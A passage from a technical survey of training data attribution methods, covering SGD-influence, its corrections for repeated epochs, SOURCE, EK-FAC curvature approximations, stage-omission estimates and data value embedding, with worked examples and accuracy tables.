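| Newsgroups | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult | Network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Newsgroups | Network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | Network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

For logistic regression, SGD-influence is close to perfect. The influence function does worse even though the loss is convex, probably because training stopped before it reached the minimum. The gap in tau is widest on MNIST, where training lasted only 5 epochs, and narrowest on Adult, where it lasted 20. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

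The network results are much weaker. A tau of 0.45 means the method orders about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A Jaccard index of 0.37 means it finds roughly 11 of the 20 most important examples. These networks had trained for only 100 steps.

The comparison for networks may also overstate SGD-influence's advantage. The influence function needs a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, so Hara and colleagues added 1.0 to every diagonal entry, a remedy Koh and Liang had suggested. This gives nearly flat directions a curvature of about 1, which shrinks the estimated effect in the directions where a change lasts longest. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper doubted that the comparison was fair and wondered whether a badly chosen constant explained the gap on MNIST. The logistic regression results needed no added constant, so they don't have this problem.

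### Cleaning a dataset with one epoch of records

Hara and colleagues then put the method to its intended use, choosing which training images to remove. They trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on either 50,000 images from MNIST or 40,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then removed the images with the most harmful estimated effects, retrained, and measured the error on test images. They repeated the experiment for 30 random splits of the data.

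Removing between 10 and 100 images reduced the test error by a statistically significant amount on both datasets. With 100 images removed, the error fell in 25 of the 30 experiments on MNIST and 26 of the 30 on CIFAR-10. Random removal gave no significant improvement, and nor did two standard methods for detecting outliers. One of these, an autoencoder, tended to pick out photographs with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which look odd but apparently do little harm. SGD-influence picked out images with confusing shapes or backgrounds. (The original idea was that a person would inspect the suggestions. In the experiments, the program simply deleted them.)

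A version that retraced only the last epoch did about as well, and on MNIST it reduced the number of stored parameter vectors from about 15,600 to about 780. The main comparison suited this version, because the retrained networks used all the data for 19 epochs and omitted the chosen images only in the twentieth, which is exactly the counterfactual run that a last-epoch estimate describes. However, Hara and colleagues also retrained with the images omitted from all 20 epochs and reached the same conclusion.

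Later experiments suggest why the shortcut works for cleaning and where it would fail. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, trained small models to tell ones from sevens after giving 25 training images the wrong label. They ranked the images by estimated effect and counted how many of the 25 were among the 25 most harmful. For a convolutional network, the average results over 16 runs were as follows:

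| Ranking | Wrong labels found, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 15.0 |
| SGD-influence, first epoch | 18.4 |
| SGD-influence, whole run | 21.8 |
| SGD-influence, last epoch | 23.6 |
| Retraining without each image | 21.8 |

Xu and Wu explain that mislabelled images stand out more clearly as the model converges, because by then it fits most of the correctly labelled images, so their gradients are small. But using the whole run sometimes worked better than using only the last epoch. For logistic regression with 51 wrong labels, using the whole run found 48.7 of them, compared with 42.9 for the last epoch.

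In the table, the last epoch alone finds wrong labels better than exact retraining does, so success at this task doesn't show how accurately a method predicts retraining. The late part of training is a poor guide to what would happen if an example were dropped from the whole run. In an MNIST network, the ranking of examples by their effect in the late stage had a tau of only 0.20 with the ranking for the whole run, compared with 0.81 for the middle stage.

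### Effects within a chosen window

Dynamic Influence Tracker is designed mainly to measure an example's effect over any chosen window of training. Its score for the window from step t₁ to step t₂ is the effect of dropping the example on the loss at t₂ minus the effect at t₁. If dropping an example would raise the loss by 0.02 at step 500 and by 0.05 at step 800, the score for that window is 0.03. The counterfactual run omits the example throughout training, not just within the window.

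The algorithm carries two query vectors backward, one from each end of the window, and subtracts one set of inner products from the other. It has to carry both vectors back to the first step, even if the window is late in training, because the difference between the two runs at t₁ depends on every earlier use of the example.

When the window covers the whole run, the formula is the same as for SGD-influence, so Xu and Wu's accuracy tests are also a second test of the older method. Their results for networks were much better than those of Hara and colleagues. On the newsgroup posts, tau was 0.71, compared with 0.45 in the earlier tests. On MNIST, it was 0.87 for the roughly two thirds of examples whose influence stayed steady throughout training, and 0.63 for those whose influence fluctuated most. Since the formula is the same, the difference presumably comes from the networks and the training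 settings, so a single accuracy figure for SGD-influence on "small networks" would mean little.

Xu and Wu also applied the method to a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which they fine-tuned for one epoch on photographs. They had relabelled 100 to 300 pictures of bramblings, a kind of finch, as daisies, and the method found at least 98% of them in a pool of 1,000. The result shows that the backward pass can run on a model of that size. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because a bird labelled as a flower is an easy error to find and Xu and Wu did not compare these scores with retraining.

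### Generative adversarial networks

*Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) extended SGD-influence to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is the network of interest, but only the discriminator receives the training images. Dropping one of these images therefore changes the discriminator first, and later changes the generator through the discriminator's outputs.

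The step Jacobian therefore has to cover both sets of parameters. Terashita and colleagues replace the Hessian with the derivative of both networks' gradients with respect to both networks' parameters, a matrix with four blocks. Two blocks are ordinary Hessians, one for each network. The other two describe how a change in one network alters the other's gradient, which is how a missing image affects the generator. The two networks minimise different losses, so the matrix is not symmetric, and the backward pass has to multiply by its transpose.

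The choice of u also changes, because a generator's loss depends on how good the discriminator is and is a poor measure of image quality. Terashita and colleagues use the gradient of a quality measure such as the inception score, which a separate trained classifier computes from the generated images. In their experiments, the method correctly inferred how removing training images would change such measures, and removing the images it identified as harmful improved the scores. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) derives two further estimators from the same kind of joint matrix and compares their error bounds.

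### What the two theorems guarantee

Hara and colleagues proved one error bound for convex losses and another for non-convex losses, but neither gives much assurance that a particular estimate is accurate.

The convex bound applies when every curvature lies between two positive numbers, λ and Λ, and the learning rate is at most 1/Λ. Suppose that training omits an example at step k, and write h(a) for the size that the resulting change would have at the end of training if the curvature were a at every later step:

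h(a) = (ηₖ/|Bₖ|) · ‖∇ℓ(z, θₖ)‖ · (1 − ηₖ₊₁a)(1 − ηₖ₊₂a) ⋯ (1 − η_{T−1}a)

A lemma in the paper shows that the true and estimated changes in the parameters both have sizes between h(Λ) and h(λ). The theorem states that the distance between the two changes is at most √(2(h(λ)² + h(Λ)²)).

This bound is always more than 1.4 times h(λ), the largest size that the true change can have. Guessing zero for every example would have a better guarantee, because the error would be at most h(λ). For example, if the initial change has size 1, the learning rate is 0.1, the curvatures are between 1 and 5, and there are ten later steps, then h(λ) is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and h(Λ) is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001. The error from guessing zero is then at most 0.35, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.49 for SGD-influence. The bound shrinks during training only because the effect itself fades. The evidence that the method works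 on convex losses comes from the experiments.

The non-convex theorem takes a learning rate of γ/√T. It assumes that no gradient is larger than G, that no curvature exceeds Λ, and that the Hessian changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the parameters. The error is then at most

exp(O(γΛ√T)) · γ²TG²L/Λ

The exponential makes this bound enormous for any realistic run. If the exponent is √T, the first factor is about 22,000 after 100 steps and about 3 × 10⁴³ after 10,000. The proof assumes that every step Jacobian stretches the accumulated error by the greatest possible amount, 1 + ηΛ, although in practice many directions shrink at each step. The bound correctly gives an error of zero in the quadratic case, where L is zero. But it doesn't cover the networks in the accuracy test, because the Hessian of a ReLU network can jump, so no finite L exists.

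One NeurIPS reviewer considered the first theorem unimportant, since the convex case was already well understood, and the second not useful. Another pointed out that the non-convex bound becomes loose as the number of steps grows. This problem is worse for Xu and Wu's bound for time windows, which at a fixed learning rate grows exponentially in the number of steps itself.

Both of Hara and colleagues' theorems also concern an example that appears only once in training, but their experiments ran for 5 to 20 epochs. Repeating an example introduces a separate error.

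### Examples that recur over many epochs

When training lasts several epochs, SGD-influence estimates the effect of dropping the example from each epoch separately and adds up the results. A model with one parameter shows what this leaves out. Every batch contains the same four examples, so each step is a full epoch. Example z has loss ½(θ − 1)², and the other three each have loss ½θ². The learning rate is 0.5 and θ starts at 0. With all four examples, θ moves towards 0.25. Without z it stays at 0, so the true effect of dropping z approaches −0.25.

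SGD-influence adds (0.5/4)(θ − 1) at each step for the missing gradient of z, and multiplies everything it has accumulated so far by the step Jacobian, 0.5:

| Epochs | True effect on θ | Simple sum | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1250 | −0.1250 | −0.1250 |
| 2 | −0.1875 | −0.1719 | −0.1875 |
| 3 | −0.2188 | −0.1875 | −0.2188 |
| Many | −0.2500 | −0.1875 | −0.2500 |

The simple sum is right after one epoch but ends up a quarter too small. The error arises because the step Jacobian of 0.5 is for a batch of four examples, all of which shrink the gap between the two runs. In the counterfactual run, z is missing from the second batch as well as the first, so only three examples shrink the gap, and the correct factor is 1 − 0.5 × ¾, or 0.625. The Taylor expansion of the gradients adds no error, because the losses are quadratic.

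The simple sum is still the exact derivative of the final parameter with respect to z's weight in the loss. Reducing the weight by a tenth would have a long-run effect of −0.0192, and a tenth of the simple sum is −0.0188. The error becomes large only when one extrapolates from a small reduction to complete removal. After many epochs, the simple sum here also equals the influence function's value, −0.1875. None of this affects TSLOO, which omits z from only one update.

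Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, correct the sum by changing the step Jacobian whenever the dropped example comes round again. At those steps they use

I − ηₜHₜ + (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) H_z

where H_z is the Hessian of the dropped example's own loss. The added term takes that example's share out of the batch Hessian, and it turns 0.5 into 0.625 in the one-parameter model. (Xu and Wu leave out the same term and include it in their error bound as an unknown of limited size.)

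Shi and colleagues repeated the accuracy test of Hara and colleagues with 400 training examples and 20 random seeds. For logistic regression, the correction made the most difference on the newsgroup posts, where tau rose from 0.91 to 0.97 and the Jaccard index for the most influential tenth of the examples rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Text may be especially sensitive to the missing term. If a word occurs in only one post, that post supplies nearly all the curvature the data provide for the word's parameter, so removing the post greatly changes the step Jacobian in that direction.

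For networks, the gains were small compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.13 to 0.16. Tau rose from 0.406 to 0.422 on Adult, from 0.225 to 0.263 on the newsgroup posts and from 0.401 to 0.406 on MNIST. Most of the method's error on networks must therefore come from something other than the simple addition of epochs, such as curvature that differs between the two runs.

The correction matters more as training gets longer. Shi and colleagues compared the two estimates at intervals during 40-epoch runs on the newsgroup posts. For logistic regression, the correction reduced the typical error by 1% at epoch 2 and by 86% at epoch 38. For a network, the simple sum's Jaccard index for the top tenth fell from 0.82 to below 0.7, while the corrected version's stayed above 0.8. These were the largest effects among the batch sizes and learning rates they tried.

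Their experiments also show that the estimates get much worse without any Jacobian product. TracIn, a widely used method that only compares gradients along the run, had a tau of 0.82 on MNIST after 4 epochs but −0.15 after 32.

Better estimates led to slightly better data cleaning. On CIFAR-10, removing the examples that the corrected method chose lowered the test error to 15.5% at best, compared with about 15.8% for the original method. Both figures are averages over five seeds.

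Shi and colleagues also support the correction with error bounds, but these are unreliable. They state that, for strongly convex losses, the error of the simple sum shrinks in proportion to 1/N over N steps. The one-parameter model satisfies their conditions over the range where both runs stay, and their bound after 20 steps is 0.025. The actual error at that point is 0.0625, and it never falls to zero. One of the proofs defines the estimate's error as the whole difference between the two runs, which is a different quantity.

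The main obstacle to using the correction is the amount of computation it needs. SGD-influence can score every example in one backward pass because all the examples share the same step Jacobians. The corrected Jacobians differ between examples, so each example needs its own vector and a Hessian-vector product at every step. For 400 examples, this multiplies the work by about 400. Retraining without each example in turn would need only a gradient per example per step, so the full corrected estimate takes more computation than the exact answer. Shi and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by, for example, treating only the last layer of the network, applying the correction at random half the time, or using it only in the early epochs.

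Even the uncorrected method is too slow for many purposes. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as highly time-consuming and therefore hard to apply. The paper also notes that the method was designed for plain SGD and doesn't account for other optimizers such as Adam.

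## SOURCE: replacing thousands of steps with a few averaged segments

SGD-influence needs the parameters from every training step. Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to work from a handful of checkpoints instead. The name stands for "segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation", and unrolling means differentiating through the training steps one at a time. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the steps within each segment as statistically alike, which reduces the long Jacobian product to a short formula for each segment.

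### Averaging over the order of the data

SOURCE starts from the same Jacobian product as SGD-influence, but it estimates the effect of removing an example averaged over runs that start from the same parameters and draw their batches at random. Bae and colleagues average over runs because they regard the effect in any one run as noisy and idiosyncratic. Removing an example from a single run changes only the updates that would have used it, but averaged over many runs, the removal changes every update slightly. With N training examples and |B| examples in a batch, each example appears |B|/N times per batch on average, so removing it changes the average update by η/N times its gradient.

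SOURCE assumes that the average Hessian, the example's average gradient and the learning rate stay constant within a segment. It also assumes that the Hessians and gradients at different steps are statistically independent. This ignores the correlation between neighbouring steps, which tend to have similar Hessians because the parameters move slowly, even though each step's batch is chosen independently at random.

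### Two formulas for each segment

Let a segment have K steps, with average learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g for the example in question. A change that already exists when the segment begins passes through K step Jacobians. Because of the independence assumption, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

(I − ηH)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH)

A matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as the matrix, so in a direction with curvature σ, the segment multiplies an earlier change by exp(−ηKσ).

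The segment also adds changes of its own, because the counterfactual run leaves the example out of the segment's batches. Omitting it from the last step adds ηg/N. Omitting it from the step before adds (I − ηH)ηg/N, since that change passes through one more step Jacobian, and so on back to the start of the segment. These terms form a geometric series:

(η/N) [I + (I − ηH) + ⋯ + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] g ≈ (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

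In a direction with curvature σ, this multiplies g/N by

F(σ) = (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

When the curvature is high, F(σ) is close to 1/σ, the factor in the influence function. When the curvature is near zero, F(σ) is close to ηK, the sum of the learning rates. Bae and colleagues point out that 1/(σ + 1/(ηK)) behaves in much the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the quantities are as follows:

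| Curvature σ | Share of an earlier change that survives | F(σ) | 1/(σ + 1/(ηK)) | 1/σ | ηK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 | 10 |

The influence function's factor of 1/σ is ten times too large in the flattest direction, because 100 steps are not enough for the parameters to settle there. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a hand-chosen constant to the Hessian's diagonal. SOURCE with one segment is roughly an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), so the length of training and the learning rate determine the constant. Hara and colleagues used damping of 1.0 in their accuracy tests, a value that would suit a run of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

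To combine several segments, SOURCE multiplies each segment's contribution by the exponentials of all the later segments and adds up the results. Suppose two segments are like the one in the table, each with a curvature of 0.1 and a gradient of 1. The second contributes 6.32/N. The first contributes 6.32/N multiplied by the second segment's exponential, 0.37, or 2.33/N, so the total is 8.65/N. The formula for a single segment of 200 steps gives the same answer because the two halves are identical. SOURCE divides the run because real segments differ in curvature, gradient and learning rate.

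The exponential is a good substitute for (1 − ησ)ᴷ only if ησ is well below 1. At a curvature of 21 and a learning rate of 0.1, real steps amplify a change, but the exponential shrinks it almost to zero.

### An average over steps

SOURCE does not use the positions at which an example appeared. Suppose an example appears once in the 100-step segment above. In a direction with curvature 1, 0.003% of the resulting change survives to the end of the segment if the example appeared in the first step, and all of it survives if it appeared in the last. SOURCE uses 10% in both cases, the average over all 100 positions. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the true shares are 91% and 100%, and SOURCE uses 95%.

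SOURCE can therefore distinguish early training from late training, but not step 200 from step 210, so it doesn't estimate TSLOO. This loss of detail matters most for a language model trained for a single pass over its data, because each example then appears at only one step. Shorter segments give finer resolution but require more checkpoints and computation.

### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

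Both formulas need the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. Bae and colleagues approximate them with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. For the usual loss functions, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This avoids numerical problems, since a curvature of −1 would make exp(−ηKσ) about 22,000 in the example above. However, it also means that under plain SGD, SOURCE can predict only that a change will shrink or persist, even when it would actually grow.

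EK-FAC then ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, a weight's gradient is the activation it multiplies times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. The curvature entry for two weights is the average of a product of two activations and two output gradients. EK-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients are independent, so it can multiply the average product of the two activations by the average product of the two output gradients.

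EK-FAC needs far less memory than the full curvature matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries and take up 4 terabytes. EK-FAC stores one matrix of a million entries for the inputs and another for the outputs, and computes the eigenvectors from them. The "eigenvalue correction" adds another million numbers, which are the measured curvatures along the directions defined by these eigenvectors. The two matrices and the correction take up 12 megabytes in total.

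SOURCE averages these statistics over the checkpoints in each segment. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that uses EK-FAC once, at the end of training. For a billion-parameter model, the six checkpoints take up only 24 GB. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and computes the statistics once per segment.

Other optimizers need adjustments. For SGD with momentum, Bae and colleagues divide the learning rate by one minus the momentum factor, so a factor of 0.9 makes the effective rate ten times higher. For AdamW, they add a matrix that rescales the gradients and assume it also stays constant within a segment. This matrix makes the exponential hard to compute with EK-FAC, so they use only the diagonal of the Hessian for that part.

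### TracIn and HYDRA

Two earlier methods avoid the Hessian altogether. For a training example z, the fast version of HYDRA gives the score

Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z_test, θ_T) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

with the sum over the steps that used z. In the table of factors, this amounts to using the last column, ηK, for every direction. At a curvature of 1 the factor is ten times too large.

TracIn compares the gradients of the test example and the training example at the same checkpoint:

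Σ η_c ∇ℓ(z_test, θ_c) · ∇ℓ(z, θ_c)

with the sum over the saved checkpoints c. Each term estimates how much an update on the training example would reduce the test loss straight away. TracIn doesn't take account of what later training does to that improvement, and Bae and colleagues describe its connection to the counterfactual as unclear.

In the quadratic three-step run, step A immediately reduces its own loss by 0.095, and TracIn with a checkpoint at every step estimates this reduction as 0.1. But skipping A would raise the final loss by only 0.0161, because B and C close most of the gap between the runs with and without A. HYDRA estimates this effect as 0.031, and the full backward pass estimates it as 0.015.

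### Tests against retraining

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. Their largest model was GPT-2, with 120 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on WikiText-2. SOURCE used six checkpoints in three equal segments, for early, middle and late training, and TracIn used the same checkpoints. The influence function and TRAK both used the final checkpoint. The influence function used EK-FAC, while TRAK compressed the gradients into a few hundred to about 20,000 random combinations.

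The main measure was the LDS for random subsets containing half of the training data. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE had the highest score on every task. When each method averaged its scores over ten runs, SOURCE was still ahead on every task except CIFAR-10. The fullest comparison used a small network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing:

| Method | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
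|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HYDRA needs the parameters from every step, yet it scored well below an influence function that uses only the final parameters. On this task, using an approximate Hessian helped more than using a complete record of training without a Hessian. Another method trained 512 models on random halves of the data and compared the models trained on a given example with the rest. It scored only 0.11.

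Some of SOURCE's advantage over the influence function may come from damping. Bae and colleagues gave the influence function a damping constant of 0.00000001. The one-segment version of SOURCE implies a constant of about 0.002 for the learning rate, momentum and number of steps in the FashionMNIST experiment. In a direction with curvature 0.00001, the influence function multiplies the gradient by about 100,000 and the one-segment formula by about 560. SOURCE did well in the experiments with one segment and usually better with three, so both the damping and the division into segments seem to help.

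The LDS suits SOURCE because both concern the average over training runs. The results are weaker evidence about single examples, because every method's scores dropped sharply when the subsets left out just one example. Bae and colleagues attribute this drop to the randomness of retraining, which can hide the small effect of a single example.

They also tested whether the methods could find the training examples behind a particular prediction. For each of 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, they removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained. Removals based on SOURCE's scores caused more misclassifications than those based on the other methods' scores on all four datasets, including CIFAR-10.

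### Short runs and successive datasets

Bae and colleagues also tried two kinds of training that break the influence function's assumption of convergence. In one, they corrupted 30% of the labels in FashionMNIST and 30% of the target values in Concrete, a small dataset on the strength of concrete. They stopped training after three epochs, before the networks could fit the errors. The influence function did worse than TracIn on both datasets, although it had done better after longer training. SOURCE, with one checkpoint per epoch, did best.

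The influence function is less accurate when training stops early, even when the loss is convex. Bae and colleagues trained linear regression and logistic regression for three epochs, and SOURCE with a single segment beat the influence function for every subset size. The gap narrowed as training went on. When they solved for the exact minimum, the influence function predicted the results of retraining well, even when only one example was removed.

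The other kind of training used two datasets in succession. One network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees for 20 epochs, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees for another 10. A larger image network trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. The task was to predict how removing examples from the first dataset would change the final model's behaviour on test images like those in the second.

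SOURCE handles two-stage training by computing the contribution of the first stage and multiplying it by the exponential for the second stage, which removes whatever the second stage would erase. For the influence function and TRAK, Bae and colleagues merged the two datasets. Across the short runs and the two-stage runs, SOURCE's scores from a single run were typically higher than those of the other methods averaged over ten runs.

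These tests covered small networks and fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically as a large transformer trains from scratch, so three segments might be too few.

### The error from EK-FAC

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much accuracy EK-FAC loses. Its method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it by repeatedly multiplying by the Gauss-Newton Hessian itself, without assuming that layers or activations are independent. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas the older iterative method can take thousands.

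ASTRA raised the LDS of both the influence function and SOURCE in almost every setting. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10, where the network uses convolution layers. These layers apply the same weights at every position in an image, and EK-FAC requires extra assumptions to handle them, such as that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated. Averaged over several runs, the influence function scored 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC may therefore also be responsible for SOURCE's weaker result on CIFAR-10.

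The gains also depended on handling the flat directions accurately. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the directions of high curvature, the scores fell substantially. Stopping the iterative method early is therefore risky, because J iterations with a step size of α give roughly the same result as a damping constant of 1/(αJ). The mathematics is the same as for SOURCE, with solver iterations in place of training steps.

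### Convergence to the influence function

As a segment gets longer, exp(−ηKσ) approaches zero and F(σ) approaches 1/σ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a similar result without assuming that the Hessian stays constant. It follows the parameters θₜ together with a response rₜ, the derivative of the parameters with respect to how much weight the example loses. For plain SGD, the response changes at each step according to

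rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

where the last term applies only if batch t contains z. Once the parameters have nearly stopped moving, each step shrinks the response through the Hessian and adds to it through the example's gradient. The two balance, on average, when the response is (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), which is the influence function's estimate of the change in the parameters.

The theorem requires the following conditions:

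- The Hessian of the average loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and don't change too abruptly.
- The learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one, as with a rate of 1/t.
- The parameters and the response remain bounded.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima stay a fixed distance above zero.
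- Near the minima, training with infinitely small steps converges quickly enough, and at a uniform rate.

If training converges to a local minimum under these conditions, the response converges with probability 1 to the influence function's value plus an unknown component in the flat directions. This holds even if the loss is non-convex and has many minima. If training ends at a saddle point instead, the response should diverge.

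The flat component depends on the path training took, so the order of the data can still affect it after infinitely many steps. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, this component is zero and the convergence is exact. The fourth condition matters because nothing shrinks a change in a flat direction, so the response would grow without limit if the example kept pushing the parameters that way.

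The theorem applies to an example that training uses repeatedly. A skipped step adds to the response only once, and later steps erase that change in every curved direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the last 50 steps account for 99.5% of the influence function's value. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the influence function accurately estimates the effect of one early step, however long training continues. A real run also stops after a finite number of steps, and a constant learning rate breaks the second condition.

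*Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares the influence function's predictions with those from following every training step, using the Concrete dataset. The correlation rose to about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions had little effect on the model's outputs. These results support the theorem for a small regression network trained to convergence, which is the easiest case for the influence function.

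### Omitting a whole stage

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of omitting all the updates in a stage of training, for SGD with momentum and weight decay. Weight decay adds λθ to the gradient, which pulls the parameters towards zero. With a momentum factor μ, their version of the update is

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + gₜ + λθₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜvₜ₊₁

The estimate has to track changes in both the parameters θ and the velocity v. Skipping step t initially changes the parameters by ηₜvₜ₊₁ and the velocity by vₜ − vₜ₊₁. Each later step then multiplies these changes by a step Jacobian with four blocks:

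| | From a change in θ | From a change in v |
|---|---|---|
| To θ | I − η(H + λI) | −ημI |
| To v | H + λI | μI |

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of each skipped step in this way and add up the effects over the stage. This introduces an avoidable error, because each estimate carries its change through the later steps of the same stage, which the counterfactual run also skips. In the quadratic three-step run, omitting both A and B leaves the parameter at 0, so the true effect is 0 − 0.688 = −0.688. The separate estimates for A and B are −0.048 and −0.608, which add up to −0.656.

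A simpler calculation gives the exact answer in this case. The counterfactual run's state stays the same during the omitted stage, so the difference between the counterfactual and actual runs at the end of the stage is the state before it minus the state after it. Here that is 0 − 0.86 = −0.86, which C multiplies by 0.8 to give −0.688. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to prove their error bound, so the proof doesn't directly cover the sum that defines their score.

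The bound grows with the square of the total size of the omitted updates and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. If the exponent grows by 0.02 per step, the exponential factor reaches about 485 million after 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that late stages and stable training are the easiest to analyse.

They tested the estimates by retraining without each stage and measuring the correlation between true and estimated effects across test examples. The image tasks were to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and the text task was to recognise toxic comments. Each model had three stages with different data:

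| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

One can measure the effect of omitting the last stage exactly, without an estimate, by evaluating the checkpoint saved just before that stage began. The X-ray result of 0.74 therefore shows that the linear approximation can be noticeably wrong even when no training follows the omitted stage.

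Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to find where a model had learned a misleading association. They divided training on the celebrity photographs into ten stages and estimated how much each had taught the model to associate hair colour with gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of predicting gender by 0.113, while omitting the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. The scores were less useful for finding poisoned images when these were spread evenly over the batches, because every batch then looked much the same.

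Retraining may be the better choice when there are only a few stages. With three stages of equal length, retraining without the first takes two stages of work, retraining without the second takes one, and omitting the third takes none, which adds up to one full training run. In one of the paper's timing tests, a full run of fine-tuning a small set of added weights in a 410-million-parameter language model took 979 seconds, while calculating the estimates took 1,497 seconds, not counting the extra time for saving records. The calculation treats each layer separately to save memory. The estimates have an advantage when there are many stages or steps to compare, because retraining without each of n equal stages in turn takes as much work as (n − 1)/2 full runs.

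## Data value embedding: one backward recurrence for all training examples

SGD-influence needs a separate backward pass through training for each test question. Data value embedding, which Wang and colleagues propose for estimating TSLOO, needs only one pass for all questions. That pass gives each training example a vector, its embedding, which approximates how the final parameters would change if the step that used the example had left it out. The inner product of the embedding with the gradient of any test loss estimates how leaving the example out would change that loss.

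### Replacing the Hessian with gradients

Forward accumulation also produces such vectors, but it takes a separate pass for each example. Wang and colleagues avoid this by building each Hessian out of gradients that training computes anyway:

Hₜ ≈ (1/|Bₜ|) Σ g_z g_zᵀ, with the sum over the examples z in batch Bₜ

Here g_z is the gradient of example z at step t, and the outer product g_z g_zᵀ is the matrix of all products of two of its entries. (Wang and colleagues sum over the batch. Deng and colleagues restate the method with averages, which suit the usual form of SGD.)

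The approximation is meant for cross-entropy loss, −log f, where f is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Differentiating this loss twice gives

H = g gᵀ − (1/f) ∇²f

Wang and colleagues drop the second term on the grounds that f is roughly linear in the parameters near their current values.

For a single example, the squared gradient can be far from the true curvature. For a model with one parameter and f = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the true curvature is f(1 − f) and the squared gradient is (1 − f)². At f = 0.9 these are 0.09 and 0.01, and at f = 0.1 they are 0.09 and 0.81. But the errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are right. Answers to which such a model gives a probability of 90% are correct nine times out of ten, so the average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the true curvature.

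The approximation is therefore reasonable over many examples for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. It is poor for memorised data. If the model gives every training answer a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient is 99 times smaller than the curvature. The approximation also fails for squared-error losses. In the quadratic three-step run, for example, batch B has a curvature of 4 but a squared gradient of 57.8. An outer product never has negative curvature, so the method, like SOURCE, misses the growth that negative curvature causes.

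### The recurrence

The backward pass keeps a square matrix W with one row and one column per parameter. W is zero at the last step. At each step t, going backward, the program computes an embedding for every example in the batch and then updates W:

eₜ(z) = ηₜ (I − Wₜ) g_z

Wₜ₋₁ = Wₜ + (1/|Bₜ|) Σ eₜ(z) g_zᵀ

Dividing eₜ(z) by |Bₜ| gives the estimated change in the final parameters from dropping z at step t.

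The matrix I − Wₜ is the Jacobian product of all the steps after t. This holds at the last step, where W is zero and the product is empty. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that it holds at every earlier step too:

Wₜ₋₁ = Wₜ + ηₜ (I − Wₜ) Hₜ

I − Wₜ₋₁ = (I − Wₜ)(I − ηₜHₜ)

Each step back multiplies the product by one more step Jacobian, on the right.

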